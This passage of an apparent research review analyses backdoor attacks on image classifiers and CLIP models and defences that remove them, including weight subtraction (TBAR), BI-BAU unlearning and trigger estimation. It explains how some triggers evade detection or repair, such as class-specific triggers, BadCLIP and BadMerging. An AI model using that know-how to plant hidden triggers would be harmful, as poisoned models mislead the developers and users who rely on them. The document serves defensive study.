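$$\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_1)^\top(\theta_2-\theta_1)=0\quad\text{for every triggered input } x$$

In a network linearised around $\theta_1$, clean training then leaves every triggered output unchanged, so the backdoor persists. The clean task's weight change does not act on triggered inputs, which is one half of the linear condition from the previous section. Removing the backdoor depends on the other half, that the backdoor task's weight change does not act on clean inputs.

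The training curves support the two-stage picture. After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 93% for every attack, while clean accuracy was still between 68% and 82%. Zhang and colleagues also trained one network for 10 epochs on poisoned data and then for 100 epochs on clean images alone. Its ASR was still 100% at the end, which is direct evidence that clean training did not disturb this backdoor.

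The score is weaker evidence because it compares two average gradients, whereas the condition concerns each input and the whole weight change. In the two-weight model from the previous section, the output gradients on the clean and triggered inputs are only 45° apart, yet subtracting the backdoor's vector removed the backdoor exactly, so a small angle doesn't rule out a clean removal. Two averages can also be nearly orthogonal even if many individual gradients overlap, which means that a large angle doesn't guarantee a clean removal.

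### The linearity score

The linearity score estimates how closely an affine map (a linear function plus a constant) describes the part of the network that carries the backdoor. To find that part, Zhang and colleagues rank the neurons in each layer by their contribution on triggered images and keep the top 3%. They measure contribution with Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among components. They then add random noise to the input of this sub-network, record how each layer's inputs and outputs change, and fit a linear regression that predicts the output changes from the input changes. The score is the regression's $R^2$, which is 1 if the output changes are an exact linear function of the input changes.

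They attribute high scores to the very large neuron activations that triggers produce. The standard activation function, $\max(0,z)$, is linear for positive $z$, so a strongly activated sub-network behaves almost linearly.

The linearity score measures linearity in the signal passing through the network, not in the weights. The product network $f(x)=w_1w_2x$ is linear in $x$, but its two orthogonal task vectors interfered. A backdoor with a high linearity score may be easier to detect, but task arithmetic won't necessarily work on it.

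### Scores and failed defences

The study covers 14 attacks and 12 defences on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, which has German traffic signs in 43 classes. It uses the convolutional image classifiers ResNet-18 and WRN. The main comparison of scores uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and includes 13 of the attacks. After 100 epochs, the angles for these attacks ranged from 43.0° to 78.8°, with seven above 70°, and linearity ranged from 0.68 to 1.00. A clean network had an angle of 42.3° and a linearity of 0.47.

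The table shows the ASR that remained on CIFAR-10 for seven of the attacks after each of four repair methods. Fine-pruning and ANP remove suspect neurons, while NAD and SEAM retrain the network to forget the backdoor.

| Attack | Trigger | Angle | Linearity | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 78.8° | 0.99 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Lira | faint noise | 72.8° | 1.00 | 60.4% | 100.0% | 21.7% | 2.0% |
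| SIG | fence-like pattern | 72.2° | 0.77 | 79.1% | 96.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | slight warping | 65.4° | 0.82 | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Instagram | photo filter | 62.4° | 0.82 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Reflection | faint reflection | 61.0° | 0.88 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 27.0% |
| Composite | mix of ordinary features | 43.0° | 0.68 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 52.4% |

The Composite attack fits the hypothesis best. Its trigger combines features that clean images also contain, its angle is almost the same as a clean network's, and no repair method brought its attack success rate below 50%. The Reflection attack has the next-smallest angle and also survived most repairs.

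The other attacks fit less well. All four methods removed the Instagram backdoor at 62.4°, but NAD had no effect on Lira at 72.8°. Across the 13 attacks, the rank correlation between the angle and the remaining ASR is only about −0.17 for fine-pruning and −0.26 for NAD, where −1 would mean that a larger angle always went with a lower ASR. NAD's results were reversed on GTSRB, where it reduced Lira's ASR to 0.02% but left Instagram's at 70.8%. Zhang and colleagues call the relation between scores and defences a noteworthy correlation, but their figures support it mainly for the attacks with the highest and lowest scores.

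The evidence on linearity has a similar limitation. For each of three attacks, 30 clean and 30 backdoored networks were trained, and a classifier was tested on telling them apart from their weights alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 1.00 for patch triggers, 0.84 for a blended image and 0.62 for WaNet. WaNet had the lowest linearity, as expected, but the blended trigger had slightly higher linearity than the patch and was harder to detect.

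### How design and architecture change the angle

An attacker can lower the angle while keeping the attack effective. The angle was about 79° for a patch trigger that worked on every class. It fell to between 47° and 50° for a trigger that worked only on images from one class, and ASR stayed above 91%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a class-specific backdoor has to use the features that identify the class, so it shares more of the network with the clean task.

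Backdoors with similar angles were not always equally easy to repair. Fine-pruning left an ASR of 50% for one pair of source and target classes but only 7% for another, although their angles were 49.4° and 50.3°. A patch backdoor that predicted the attacker's class with less confidence had an angle of 66.4° and an ASR of 17.8% after NAD, compared with 78.6° and 1.8% for the confident version. The angle for the patch stayed within about two degrees of 79° as the share of poisoned training data varied from 1% to 50%.

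The angle depends on the network as well as the attack. For the BadNets attack, it rose from 59.7° in a network with four convolutional layers to 76.2° in one with eight. Replacing ResNet-18's activation function with a smooth alternative, Softplus, reduced it from 78.8° to 47.1°, while ASR remained 100%. The increase with size agrees with the larger low-error regions that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found in larger CLIP models. But the networks in the backdoor study are all small by current standards, so extrapolating their angles to a large pre-trained model would be speculative.

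### Exact results in simple models

In a linear classifier, orthogonality can make a backdoor exactly separable. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, analyse training sets that contain a single poisoned example. Let $u$ be the direction of that example, and split the classifier's weights into a part along $u$ and a remainder:

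$$w=w_\perp+c\,u$$

Suppose every clean input is orthogonal to $u$. The loss on clean examples then depends only on $w_\perp$, and the loss on the poisoned example depends only on $c$. The usual penalty on large weights also splits, since $\lVert w\rVert^2=\lVert w_\perp\rVert^2+c^2$ when $u$ has length 1. Training therefore fits $w_\perp$ and $c$ independently, and $w_\perp$ is the same as in a classifier trained without the poisoned example. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the two classifiers agree on all clean inputs. Subtracting $c\,u$ from the weights would restore the clean classifier exactly.

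Without the orthogonality assumption, the proof shows only that the gap in expected error on clean data shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. This weaker result also covers networks with the $\max(0,z)$ activation. It guarantees that one poisoned example does little damage to clean performance, but not that the example's effect occupies separate weights.

A poisoned image normally contains ordinary content as well as a trigger, and that changes the result. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study linear classifiers for two classes whose average inputs are $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A fraction of the training examples carry a trigger in direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$, together with the wrong label. With a squared-error loss, the average learned weights have the form

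$$\theta=a\,R\mu+b\,Rv$$

where the matrix $R$ depends on the variation in the data and on the penalty for large weights. The clean class signal is then

$$\mu^\top\theta=a\,\mu^\top R\mu+b\,\mu^\top Rv$$

Flynn and colleagues assume that the trigger direction is orthogonal to $\mu$, which makes the last term vanish as the number of input dimensions grows. Without this assumption, the trigger component $b$ contributes directly to predictions on clean inputs, so removing it changes those predictions. They expect the assumption to hold normally, because a randomly chosen trigger direction is nearly orthogonal to $\mu$ in high dimensions. A trigger composed of ordinary image features, like the Composite attack's, would be an exception.

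Even with the assumption, the coefficient $a$ depends on the trigger. The poisoned examples are ordinary inputs with wrong labels, so they weaken the clean signal. A stronger trigger makes them easier to tell apart from clean examples, and they do less harm. Clean accuracy therefore rises with $\alpha$. The weights' alignment with the trigger, which governs attack success, has the approximate form

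$$v^\top\theta\approx\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

with positive constants $A$, $B$ and $C$, so it first rises and then falls. A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes showed both patterns, averaged over 25 runs. For a defender, this means that subtracting the trigger component $b\,Rv$ would disable the trigger but leave $a$ at its weakened value. Orthogonality protects the clean task from the subtraction, but it doesn't undo the damage that poisoning has already done.

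### Removal as deliberate forgetting

Zhang and colleagues explain why a backdoor persists through clean training. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends this account to removal by adding an unlearning task after the clean and backdoor tasks. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier task when a network learns a new one. It is normally a problem, but here the defender wants the network to forget the backdoor.

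Let $\theta_c$ be the weights after clean training, $\theta_b$ the weights after the backdoor task and $\theta_u$ the weights after repair. They count unlearning as complete only if $f(x;\theta_u)=f(x;\theta_c)$ on both clean and triggered inputs, so avoiding the attacker's answer isn't enough.

In a linearised model, this standard determines what the repair has to do. Write $d=\theta_b-\theta_c$ for the backdoor's weight change. The repair must satisfy

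$$\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top(\theta_u-\theta_b)=\begin{cases}-\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top d & \text{if } x \text{ is triggered}\\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is clean}\end{cases}$$

The direct solution is $\theta_u-\theta_b=-d$, which subtracts the backdoor's weight change. It also satisfies the clean condition if the backdoor had no effect on clean outputs. In the paper's first proposition, this means the unlearning task must be parallel to the backdoor task, so that it acts on the same features, and opposed to it, so that it reverses the effect. It must also be orthogonal to the clean task's weight change, $\theta_c-\theta_0$.

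A direction can be parallel to $d$ and orthogonal to $\theta_c-\theta_0$ only if $d$ and $\theta_c-\theta_0$ are orthogonal. If they overlap, the defender has to accept less backdoor removal or lower clean accuracy. Zhu, Wei and colleagues call the requirement necessary, which seems too strong for a linearised network with more weights than constraints, because other weight changes could produce the same outputs. They also rely on orthogonality to treat the backdoor as a separate task that follows clean training, and this is least justified for the attacks that are hardest to remove.

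Their second proposition turns the requirement into a rule for choosing training examples. The clean network must classify the example correctly, and the backdoored network must assign it to the attacker's class, as it would a real triggered image. The defender has neither the clean network nor the trigger, so the paper's method, BI-BAU, estimates such examples from 5% of the clean training data and trains the backdoored network to classify them correctly.

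On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the version of BI-BAU that doesn't need to know the attacker's class reduced average ASR over eight attacks from 99.6% to 1.4%. The best of eight rival methods reduced it to 10.0%. BI-BAU also lowered average clean accuracy from 89.9% to 85.6%, but the drop varied widely between attacks. It was 0.7 percentage points for WaNet, 1.9 for BadNets, 8.9 for Narcissus and 10.5 for SIG. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute the large drops to low orthogonality, but Zhang and colleagues measured a larger gradient angle for SIG than for WaNet. SIG and Narcissus also both keep the correct labels on their poisoned training images. The gradient angle may not capture the overlap that makes these backdoors hard to remove without losing accuracy.

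A low ASR also did not guarantee that a backdoor had been removed. The researchers briefly retrained repaired networks on data with a few poisoned examples, to see whether the backdoor came back faster than it would develop in a clean network. Averaged over ten attacks, ASR returned to 77.7% in networks repaired with SAU, a rival method, but only to 12.5% in those repaired with BI-BAU. For reference, they also repaired networks using the real triggered images. For the Reflection attack, this brought ASR down to 2.6%, but retraining raised it to 70.8%, which suggests that even a defender who knows the trigger can suppress a backdoor's output without removing what the network learned.

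An experiment on four attacks supports the idea that unlearning should oppose the backdoor directly. Ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately altered images, left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 65.7% after retraining. Adding the terms that align the repair with the backdoor reduced this to 6.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.8%. Terms that protect the clean task recovered most of that loss. The researchers also designed two attacks to entangle clean and backdoor features. BI-BAU reduced the average ASR of these attacks to 6.0%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points.

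They also tested BI-BAU on the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Over the same ten attacks, removing the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 6.1 on ResNet-18. This is surprising if large-scale pre-training makes behaviours easier to separate. However, BI-BAU retrains the network on estimated triggers, so the larger drop may come from poor estimates or from the retraining itself rather than from overlap between the backdoor's weight change and the clean task's.

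## Subtracting a known or estimated trigger from CLIP models

Subtracting a vector from a network's weights tests separability more directly than BI-BAU's retraining does. In October 2025, Abdelraheem and colleagues ran this test on CLIP, using both the true trigger and an estimate of it.

### The hypothesis and the method

They hypothesise that the weights of large pre-trained vision models satisfy weight disentanglement for common backdoor attacks, with clean images and triggered images as the two domains. If so, a defender who can estimate the triggered task's vector can subtract it safely.

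The method is called TBAR, short for "Trigger removal by Backdoor ARithmetic". The defender starts with the backdoored weights $\theta_b$ and a "forget set" of triggered images, each labelled with the attacker's chosen class. Fine-tuning on this set strengthens the backdoor and gives new weights $\theta_{b+t}$. The difference is the estimated trigger vector:

$$\hat\tau_t=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b$$

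The defender scales it by a coefficient $\alpha$, chosen by grid search on validation data, and subtracts it from $\theta_b$.

The two-weight model shows why TBAR can work even though training on triggered images alone produces a vector that also affects clean inputs. The poisoned weights are $(1,-2)$, and further training on the triggered input $(1,1)$ moves them in the direction $(-1,-1)$. Subtracting $\alpha$ times this vector gives $(1+\alpha,-2+\alpha)$. The triggered output becomes $-1+2\alpha$, which is correct once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5. The clean output becomes $1+\alpha$, so the subtraction changes it too, but in this model the change is in the right direction, away from the attacker's class.

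With more classes, some clean images belong to the attacker's class. If that class is "orange", the subtraction may lower the score for "orange" on photographs of oranges. Average clean accuracy would barely change even if the model failed on every orange. It would fall by one percentage point in a dataset with 100 equally common classes, and by a tenth of a point with 1,000.

Abdelraheem and colleagues also tried forget sets that mixed clean and triggered images. A higher share of triggered images consistently gave a better trade-off between ASR and clean accuracy. This makes sense if fine-tuning on clean images strengthens the clean task, because subtraction would then remove part of that task along with the backdoor.

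### Results with a known trigger

The main experiment used CLIP ViT-B/32 with its text encoder frozen. Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on SUN397 (scenes in 397 categories), CIFAR100 (small photographs in 100 classes) or a 45,000-image sample of ImageNet, and poisoned 3% of the training images. The BadNet attack places a 16-pixel-wide patch of random noise at a random position, Blended mixes noise into the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. The forget set contained 2,000 images held out of training.

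The table gives averages over four random seeds. CLIP's accuracy before any fine-tuning was 61.46% on SUN397, 62.46% on CIFAR100 and 59.58% on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Attack | CA before repair | CA after | ASR before repair | ASR after | Fine-tuning gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | BadNet | 74.43 | 70.68 | 91.40 | 1.25 | 71% |
| SUN397 | Blended | 74.72 | 73.36 | 99.92 | 0.00 | 90% |
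| SUN397 | WaNet | 74.71 | 73.31 | 99.62 | 0.00 | 89% |
| CIFAR100 | BadNet | 88.77 | 85.61 | 99.96 | 0.02 | 88% |
| CIFAR100 | Blended | 88.71 | 85.17 | 99.98 | 0.18 | 87% |
| CIFAR100 | WaNet | 88.66 | 87.61 | 99.72 | 0.04 | 96% |
| ImageNet | BadNet | 67.23 | 63.85 | 93.56 | 1.96 | 56% |
| ImageNet | Blended | 67.50 | 66.06 | 99.91 | 0.00 | 82% |
| ImageNet | WaNet | 67.64 | 65.77 | 99.86 | 0.00 | 77% |

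Subtraction almost eliminated every attack. The paper reports that the attack success rate (ASR) fell by over 98% in all cases, although the reduction for BadNet on ImageNet was 97.91%. More importantly, in the two BadNet cases where the average remaining ASR was above 1%, it varied by about 2.4 points between seeds, so in some runs the attack still succeeded a few per cent of the time.

These results assume a well-equipped defender. On SUN397, the attacker poisoned about 476 of 15,865 images (3%), while the defender had a forget set of 2,000 images with the same trigger. The size of the forget set may not matter much, however, since enlarging it brought no clear improvement in a later experiment with BadNet.

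The method did not need a precise coefficient, at least for WaNet. Changing $\alpha$ by 10% in either direction moved clean accuracy by less than half a point and left ASR near zero. But WaNet had the smallest average loss of clean accuracy, so the other attacks may be more sensitive to the coefficient.

### How much of the fine-tuning survived

Abdelraheem and colleagues report that TBAR keeps 96% of clean accuracy on average, across these experiments and a set of image-caption experiments. They divide accuracy after repair by accuracy before repair, which includes accuracy CLIP had before fine-tuning. Restoring the original CLIP weights would remove the backdoor and all of the fine-tuning, but would still score $59.58/67.23$, or 89%, on ImageNet by this measure.

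The last column of the table uses a stricter measure, which the paper doesn't calculate: the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that remains after repair. For BadNet on ImageNet, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 59.58% to 67.23%, and subtraction reduced it to 63.85%:

$$\frac{63.85-59.58}{67.23-59.58}=\frac{4.27}{7.65}\approx 56\%$$

The same repair kept 95% by the paper's measure. The average over all nine cases is 97% by that measure and 82% by the stricter one.

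The share can be low even when the loss is small. On ImageNet, fine-tuning added less than eight points, so a loss of 3.38 points equals almost half the gain. The calculation also doesn't identify which abilities the network lost, and these may include older ones as well as new ones. Still, a developer who fine-tuned the model for one task would care about the gain, and for BadNet the loss is substantial relative to that gain on two of the three datasets.

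### What the disentanglement maps add

A successful subtraction doesn't establish disentanglement, so Abdelraheem and colleagues also mapped the disentanglement error between the clean and the triggered task. They let $\alpha^*$ be the coefficient that brings ASR to zero, and took $\alpha^*\hat\tau_t$ as the triggered task's vector. For the clean task they used whatever remained of the total weight change:

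$$\hat\tau_c=(\theta_b-\theta_0)-\alpha^*\hat\tau_t$$

This definition makes part of the test circular. With both coefficients at 1, adding the two vectors to $\theta_0$ gives $\theta_b$, the backdoored network, and adding the clean vector alone gives $\theta_b-\alpha^*\hat\tau_t$, the repaired network. The clean half of the error at $(1,1)$ is therefore the share of clean images that the two networks classify differently, so a low value means only that the repair changed few clean predictions. This share can't be lower than the fall in clean accuracy, which was 3.75 points for BadNet on SUN397.

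Any vector can be subtracted from the total weight change to leave a second component, so the existence of two components is not evidence of separability either. The relevant evidence is how the network behaves with each component alone.

The triggered half of the error is more informative. At $(1,1)$ it compares the backdoored network with the pre-trained network plus the trigger vector. The backdoored network almost always predicts the attacker's class on triggered images, so the error is low only if the trigger vector alone implants the backdoor in the pre-trained network, which subtraction doesn't test. Errors at other coefficients are also independent of the repair, except at $(0,0)$, where the error is zero because all the compared networks are the same.

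Abdelraheem and colleagues take the large regions of low error around the centre of the maps as confirmation of the hypothesis. The regions support it, but a stronger test would use a clean vector from a separate network fine-tuned on the same data without poison. Work on model merging uses backdoor vectors, which rely on such a network.

### Moving a trigger vector to another model

If a trigger vector encodes the response to the trigger and little else, it should also repair other models with the same backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues extracted vectors from backdoored ImageNet models and subtracted them from backdoored models fine-tuned on CIFAR100 and SUN397. All the models had the same trigger. The target class was "orange" for the ImageNet and CIFAR100 models and "river" for the SUN397 models.

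| Model repaired | Attack | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | BadNet | 88.82 | 84.59 | 99.93 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR100 | Blended | 88.78 | 84.49 | 99.98 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR100 | WaNet | 88.78 | 87.43 | 99.80 | 0.53 |
| SUN397 | BadNet | 74.76 | 69.29 | 91.20 | 0.99 |
| SUN397 | Blended | 74.81 | 62.91 | 99.85 | 5.08 |
| SUN397 | WaNet | 74.91 | 73.84 | 99.80 | 1.72 |

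The SUN397 results are more surprising. The BadNet and WaNet vectors removed a backdoor that produces "river", although a vector that only raised the score for "orange" would have no obvious effect on it. This suggests that the vectors change how the network processes the trigger, before it assigns a class.

The transfer largely failed for Blended on SUN397. Clean accuracy fell to 62.91%, only 1.45 points above the original CLIP, so the model kept about 11% of its fine-tuning gain. The repair also left more of the attack in place than in any other case. Subtracting the SUN397 model's own vector had kept 90% of the gain and brought ASR to zero, so the model did have a separable direction, but the ImageNet vector was a poor estimate of it. Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that standard attacks induce transferable patterns rather than patterns specific to a dataset or label. The WaNet results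 fit this conclusion best, and Blended is an exception to it.

### Backdoors in the whole model

In a larger experiment, Abdelraheem and colleagues trained all of CLIP, including the text encoder, on 500,000 captioned images. They added a trigger to 1,500 of these images and paired the triggered images with captions containing the word "banana". They built the trigger vector using another 1,500 triggered images, and measured accuracy and ASR on ImageNet.

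The comparison includes CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs, and gradient ascent, which trains the network to make the attacker's answer less likely on triggered images. The comparison also adds a harder attack, BadCLIP, which optimises its patch against CLIP. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR for the larger model, ViT-L/14.

| Repair | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | BadCLIP |
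|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 / 99.9 | 74.8 / 99.9 | 74.8 / 99.8 | 74.8 / 100.0 |
| CleanCLIP | 69.0 / 1.4 | 69.3 / 0.3 | 70.6 / 0.1 | 70.6 / 73.6 |
| Gradient ascent, known trigger | 74.1 / 0.0 | 73.4 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| TBAR, known trigger | 74.2 / 0.1 | 74.3 / 0.2 | 74.1 / 0.2 | 72.7 / 0.1 |
| Gradient ascent, estimated trigger | 74.4 / 49.3 | 74.8 / 99.9 | 74.1 / 0.0 | — |
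| TBAR, estimated trigger | 74.3 / 15.3 | 73.7 / 1.2 | 74.4 / 0.0 | — |

When the trigger was known, TBAR removed all four backdoors and lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points. CleanCLIP lowered accuracy by at least four points and left most of BadCLIP in place. TBAR needed only 1.5% as many examples as CleanCLIP, but they were examples of the attack itself, which are much more informative than clean data.

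The share of accuracy kept is less misleading in this experiment because training on captions did not improve ImageNet accuracy, which started at 75.6%, so there was no gain for the repair to remove. The result shows that subtraction preserves abilities from pre-training. Tests of the smaller ViT-B/32 on other datasets support this. Its accuracy on CIFAR100 was 63.8% after the BadNet attack, 63.9% after repair with TBAR, and 48.4% after repair with CleanCLIP.

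Subtraction also reduced clean accuracy less in the larger model. For BadNet, Blended and WaNet, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 points in ViT-B/32 and by 0.5 to 0.7 points in ViT-L/14. Benign tasks also separated better in larger CLIP models.

### Why subtraction resembles gradient ascent

Gradient ascent did about as well as TBAR when the trigger was known, and slightly better against BadCLIP. The two methods have more in common than their names suggest. Let $L$ be the loss on the forget set, which is low when the network gives the attacker's answer. One step of ordinary training with step size $\eta$ produces the trigger vector

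$$\hat\tau_t=-\eta\nabla L(\theta_b)$$

and subtracting it gives

$$\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau_t=\theta_b+\alpha\eta\nabla L(\theta_b)$$

That is exactly one step of gradient ascent with step size $\alpha\eta$. Both methods then succeed because moving the weights along the gradient on triggered images does little harm to performance on clean ones. The experiments used a more complicated optimiser, so the equivalence is only approximate in practice.

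TBAR and gradient ascent behave differently over many training steps. TBAR trains the network towards an answer it already gives, so the loss approaches zero and the updates shrink. The defender then extrapolates in the opposite direction and stops at the best coefficient. Gradient ascent increases a loss that has no upper limit, so it can keep changing the weights long after the backdoor has stopped working. When Abdelraheem and colleagues extended the training, one or two epochs of gradient ascent could match TBAR, but further epochs often caused sharp drops in clean accuracy, while TBAR stayed stable. TBAR's advantage with a known trigger is therefore mostly that it is easier to control. The success of gradient ascent is further evidence that these backdoors are separable in CLIP.

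### Estimating an unknown trigger

Defenders often don't know the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues estimate it with DECREE, an existing method that searches for the smallest patch that makes CLIP's internal representations of different images similar. They add the patch to clean images and take the class that the backdoored network predicts as the attacker's target. They then use the patched images, with captions naming that class, as a substitute forget set.

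The size of the patch DECREE finds also helps indicate whether a model contains a backdoor, because the patch is smaller in a backdoored model than in a clean one. The paper describes the patches in backdoored models as an order of magnitude smaller, which is true for BadNet in ViT-L/14 (1.9% of the maximum size, compared with 30.1% for the clean model). The signal is much weaker for WaNet in ViT-B/32 (9.2% compared with 14.7%).

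Choosing the coefficient is harder without the true trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that the ASR for the true trigger kept falling after the ASR for the substitute trigger reached zero. They therefore kept increasing $\alpha$ for a fixed number of steps, typically ten, stopping early if clean accuracy fell below a threshold (for ViT-B/32, 90% of the accuracy before repair). A defender who follows this rule can't measure the ASR for the true trigger, and so can't tell whether $\alpha$ is large enough.

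In ViT-B/32, the repair brought ASR below 1% for all three attacks that DECREE could detect. Clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points for BadNet, 4.5 for WaNet and 5.8 for Blended, compared with 2.4, 1.2 and 0.9 when the trigger was known. Gradient ascent with the same estimated triggers left an ASR of 8.3% for BadNet, 35.7% for WaNet and 76.4% for Blended.

Estimated triggers gave their worst result in the larger model, ViT-L/14, although known triggers were easiest to remove from it. With an estimated BadNet trigger, the model still assigned the attacker's class to 15.28% of triggered images, compared with 0.14% with the true trigger. The model, attack and method were the same, so the likely cause is a poor estimate of the trigger vector, perhaps combined with a stricter requirement to keep 98% of clean accuracy. The paper describes its results on this model as matching the baselines in reducing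 the attack success rate, but CleanCLIP reduced BadNet's rate to 1.38%.

DECREE fails to detect BadCLIP, so there are no results for TBAR with an estimated trigger on this attack, which was also the hardest to remove with a known trigger. An attacker who knows about the defence has an incentive to use similar triggers.

When the trigger was SIG, a sinusoidal pattern, DECREE's patch made the backdoored ViT-B/32 predict "television" instead of the true target, "banana". The patch had the same effect on the original CLIP, so the prediction came from an existing bias rather than from the backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues recovered the true target by comparing the two models' class scores on the patched images and finding the class whose score had shifted most. This check requires a clean copy of the model, which a defender has for public CLIP weights but may lack for other networks. Repair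 with the estimated trigger then reduced ASR from 99.0% to 5.4% and clean accuracy from 61.4% to 55.4%. With the true trigger, ASR was 0.4% and clean accuracy was 59.0%.

### Other networks and CLIP's components

TBAR also worked in two networks with a different design or a different kind of pre-training. It reduced ASR to 5.11% or less in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained, like CLIP, on captioned images. It reduced ASR to 0.11% or less in a transformer pre-trained with DINO, which learns from ImageNet images without captions.

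The DINO model lost more clean accuracy than CLIP ViT-B/32. On CIFAR100, it lost 5.4 points for Blended and 5.0 for WaNet, compared with 3.5 and 1.1 for CLIP. DINO's narrower pre-training might explain the difference, as it might for the benign tasks in the theory section, but the two networks also differ in architecture.

Removing BadNet from ConvNeXt lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 to 9.5 points across the three datasets, compared with 1.7 to 3.7 points for the other two attacks. In CLIP, removing BadNet also lowered clean accuracy more than removing WaNet on every dataset. The gradient angles that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured in ResNet-18 would have suggested a smaller loss for BadNets than for WaNet, because the angle was larger for BadNets. The networks and the exact patches differ between the two studies, but the comparison is another reason not to use the angle alone to predict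 the loss in clean accuracy.

*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. It splits CLIP's representation of an image into contributions from the model's components. Patch attacks mainly affected attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image, and the affected heads were concentrated in the last layer. Attacks that alter the whole image mainly affected several late layers' multi-layer perceptrons, which process each position separately. Some heads in the last layer were unaffected and kept their ordinary roles, such as representing colour or location.

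This localisation makes it plausible that a backdoor can be removed without changing most of what CLIP has learned. It could also explain why removing BadNet harms benign performance, if the subtraction disturbs uninfected heads next to the infected ones. But ConvNeXt has no attention heads and removing BadNet did harm there too, so heads can't be the whole explanation. He et al. also studied representations rather than weights, and a trigger visible in one component may depend on weight changes in earlier layers.

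Their findings suggest that a defender could subtract the trigger vector only from the affected components, rather than from every weight that fine-tuning changed, as TBAR does.

### What a low attack success rate can hide

If the harmful and benign behaviours are disentangled, a repaired network should classify triggered images as the original CLIP would. Its accuracy on triggered ImageNet images should then be roughly 60%, provided the trigger does not obscure them. An attack success rate (ASR) of zero is not enough to show this, because a network that assigns all triggered images to some other wrong class would also have an ASR of zero.

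*Don't Shift the Trigger* argues that plain gradient ascent moves the trigger's effect to different classes instead of eliminating it. TBAR's subtraction resembles a step of gradient ascent, so it could in principle do the same, although its limited direction and tuned coefficient should reduce the risk.

Measuring accuracy on triggered inputs would answer the question, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) shows how much difference this can make. One experiment used a sentiment classifier with the HiddenKiller backdoor, whose trigger is a particular sentence structure. NPO, an existing method, reduced the rate at which the trigger flipped labels to 6.0%, while the paper's method left it at 20.0%. But NPO's average accuracy on triggered sentences was only 66.9%, compared with 79.4% for the paper's method and 79.0% for a retrained model. Because there are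 only two classes, many of NPO's errors were probably on sentences that belonged to the attacker's class. TBAR could do the same kind of damage to photographs of oranges.

A repaired network may also respond to triggers that the defender never tested. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) estimated the backdoor's direction in feature space as the difference between the average internal features of clean and triggered images. They then searched for small changes to each image that moved its features in that direction and made the network predict the attacker's class. After repair with the method NAD, the original triggers worked on only 7% to 10% of images, but the new changes worked on 63% to 85%.

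The backdoor may not explain all of that success. Small, optimised changes to images can also cause errors in networks without a backdoor. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, a standard attack of this type that did not use the backdoor's direction also succeeded on over 90% of images with the largest changes tested. Abad and colleagues worked with ResNet-18 and VGG-19 rather than CLIP, and did not test repair by subtraction.

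The DECREE experiments are more encouraging on this point. Subtracting a vector derived from a small patch also disabled the Blended and WaNet triggers, although these use faint noise and a slight warp, which look nothing like the patch. At least in those cases, subtraction removed more than the response to the pattern used to estimate the vector.

### A backdoor that survives merging

The last attack in the paper is BadMerging, which optimises its patch so that the backdoor still works after a developer combines the infected model with others. Abdelraheem and colleagues expected that it could resist subtraction because it might leave only a small signature in the weights. They merged a backdoored CIFAR100 vector with benign vectors for other image tasks and applied TBAR to the result. With plain addition, ASR after repair was 0.14% and clean accuracy fell from 74.02% to 73.50%. With TIES,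 a merging method that trims small changes and resolves sign conflicts, ASR fell from 99.92% to 0.05% and clean accuracy from 74.96% to 74.54%.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, are more sceptical of subtraction in merged models. They argue that editing the weights directly forces a trade-off between removing the backdoor and preserving clean accuracy, because the parameters behind the two are hard to disentangle. Yet in their threat model they write the merged weights as $\theta_0+\Delta\theta_c+\Delta\theta_b$, with separate clean and backdoor components. They therefore disagree with Abdelraheem and colleagues more about whether a defender can isolate such components than about whether they exist. The defender in *From Parameters to Feature Space* knows neither the trigger nor which of the contributed models is malicious, whereas TBAR's BadMerging result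 depends on triggered examples.

Their alternative is to train a second network that resists the backdoor and to move the merged weights part of the way towards it. They justify this by bounding how far a network's features depart from a weighted average when its weights are a weighted average of two others. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two sets of weights and $\lambda_{\max}$ limits the curvature between them, the departure is at most

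$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2}$$

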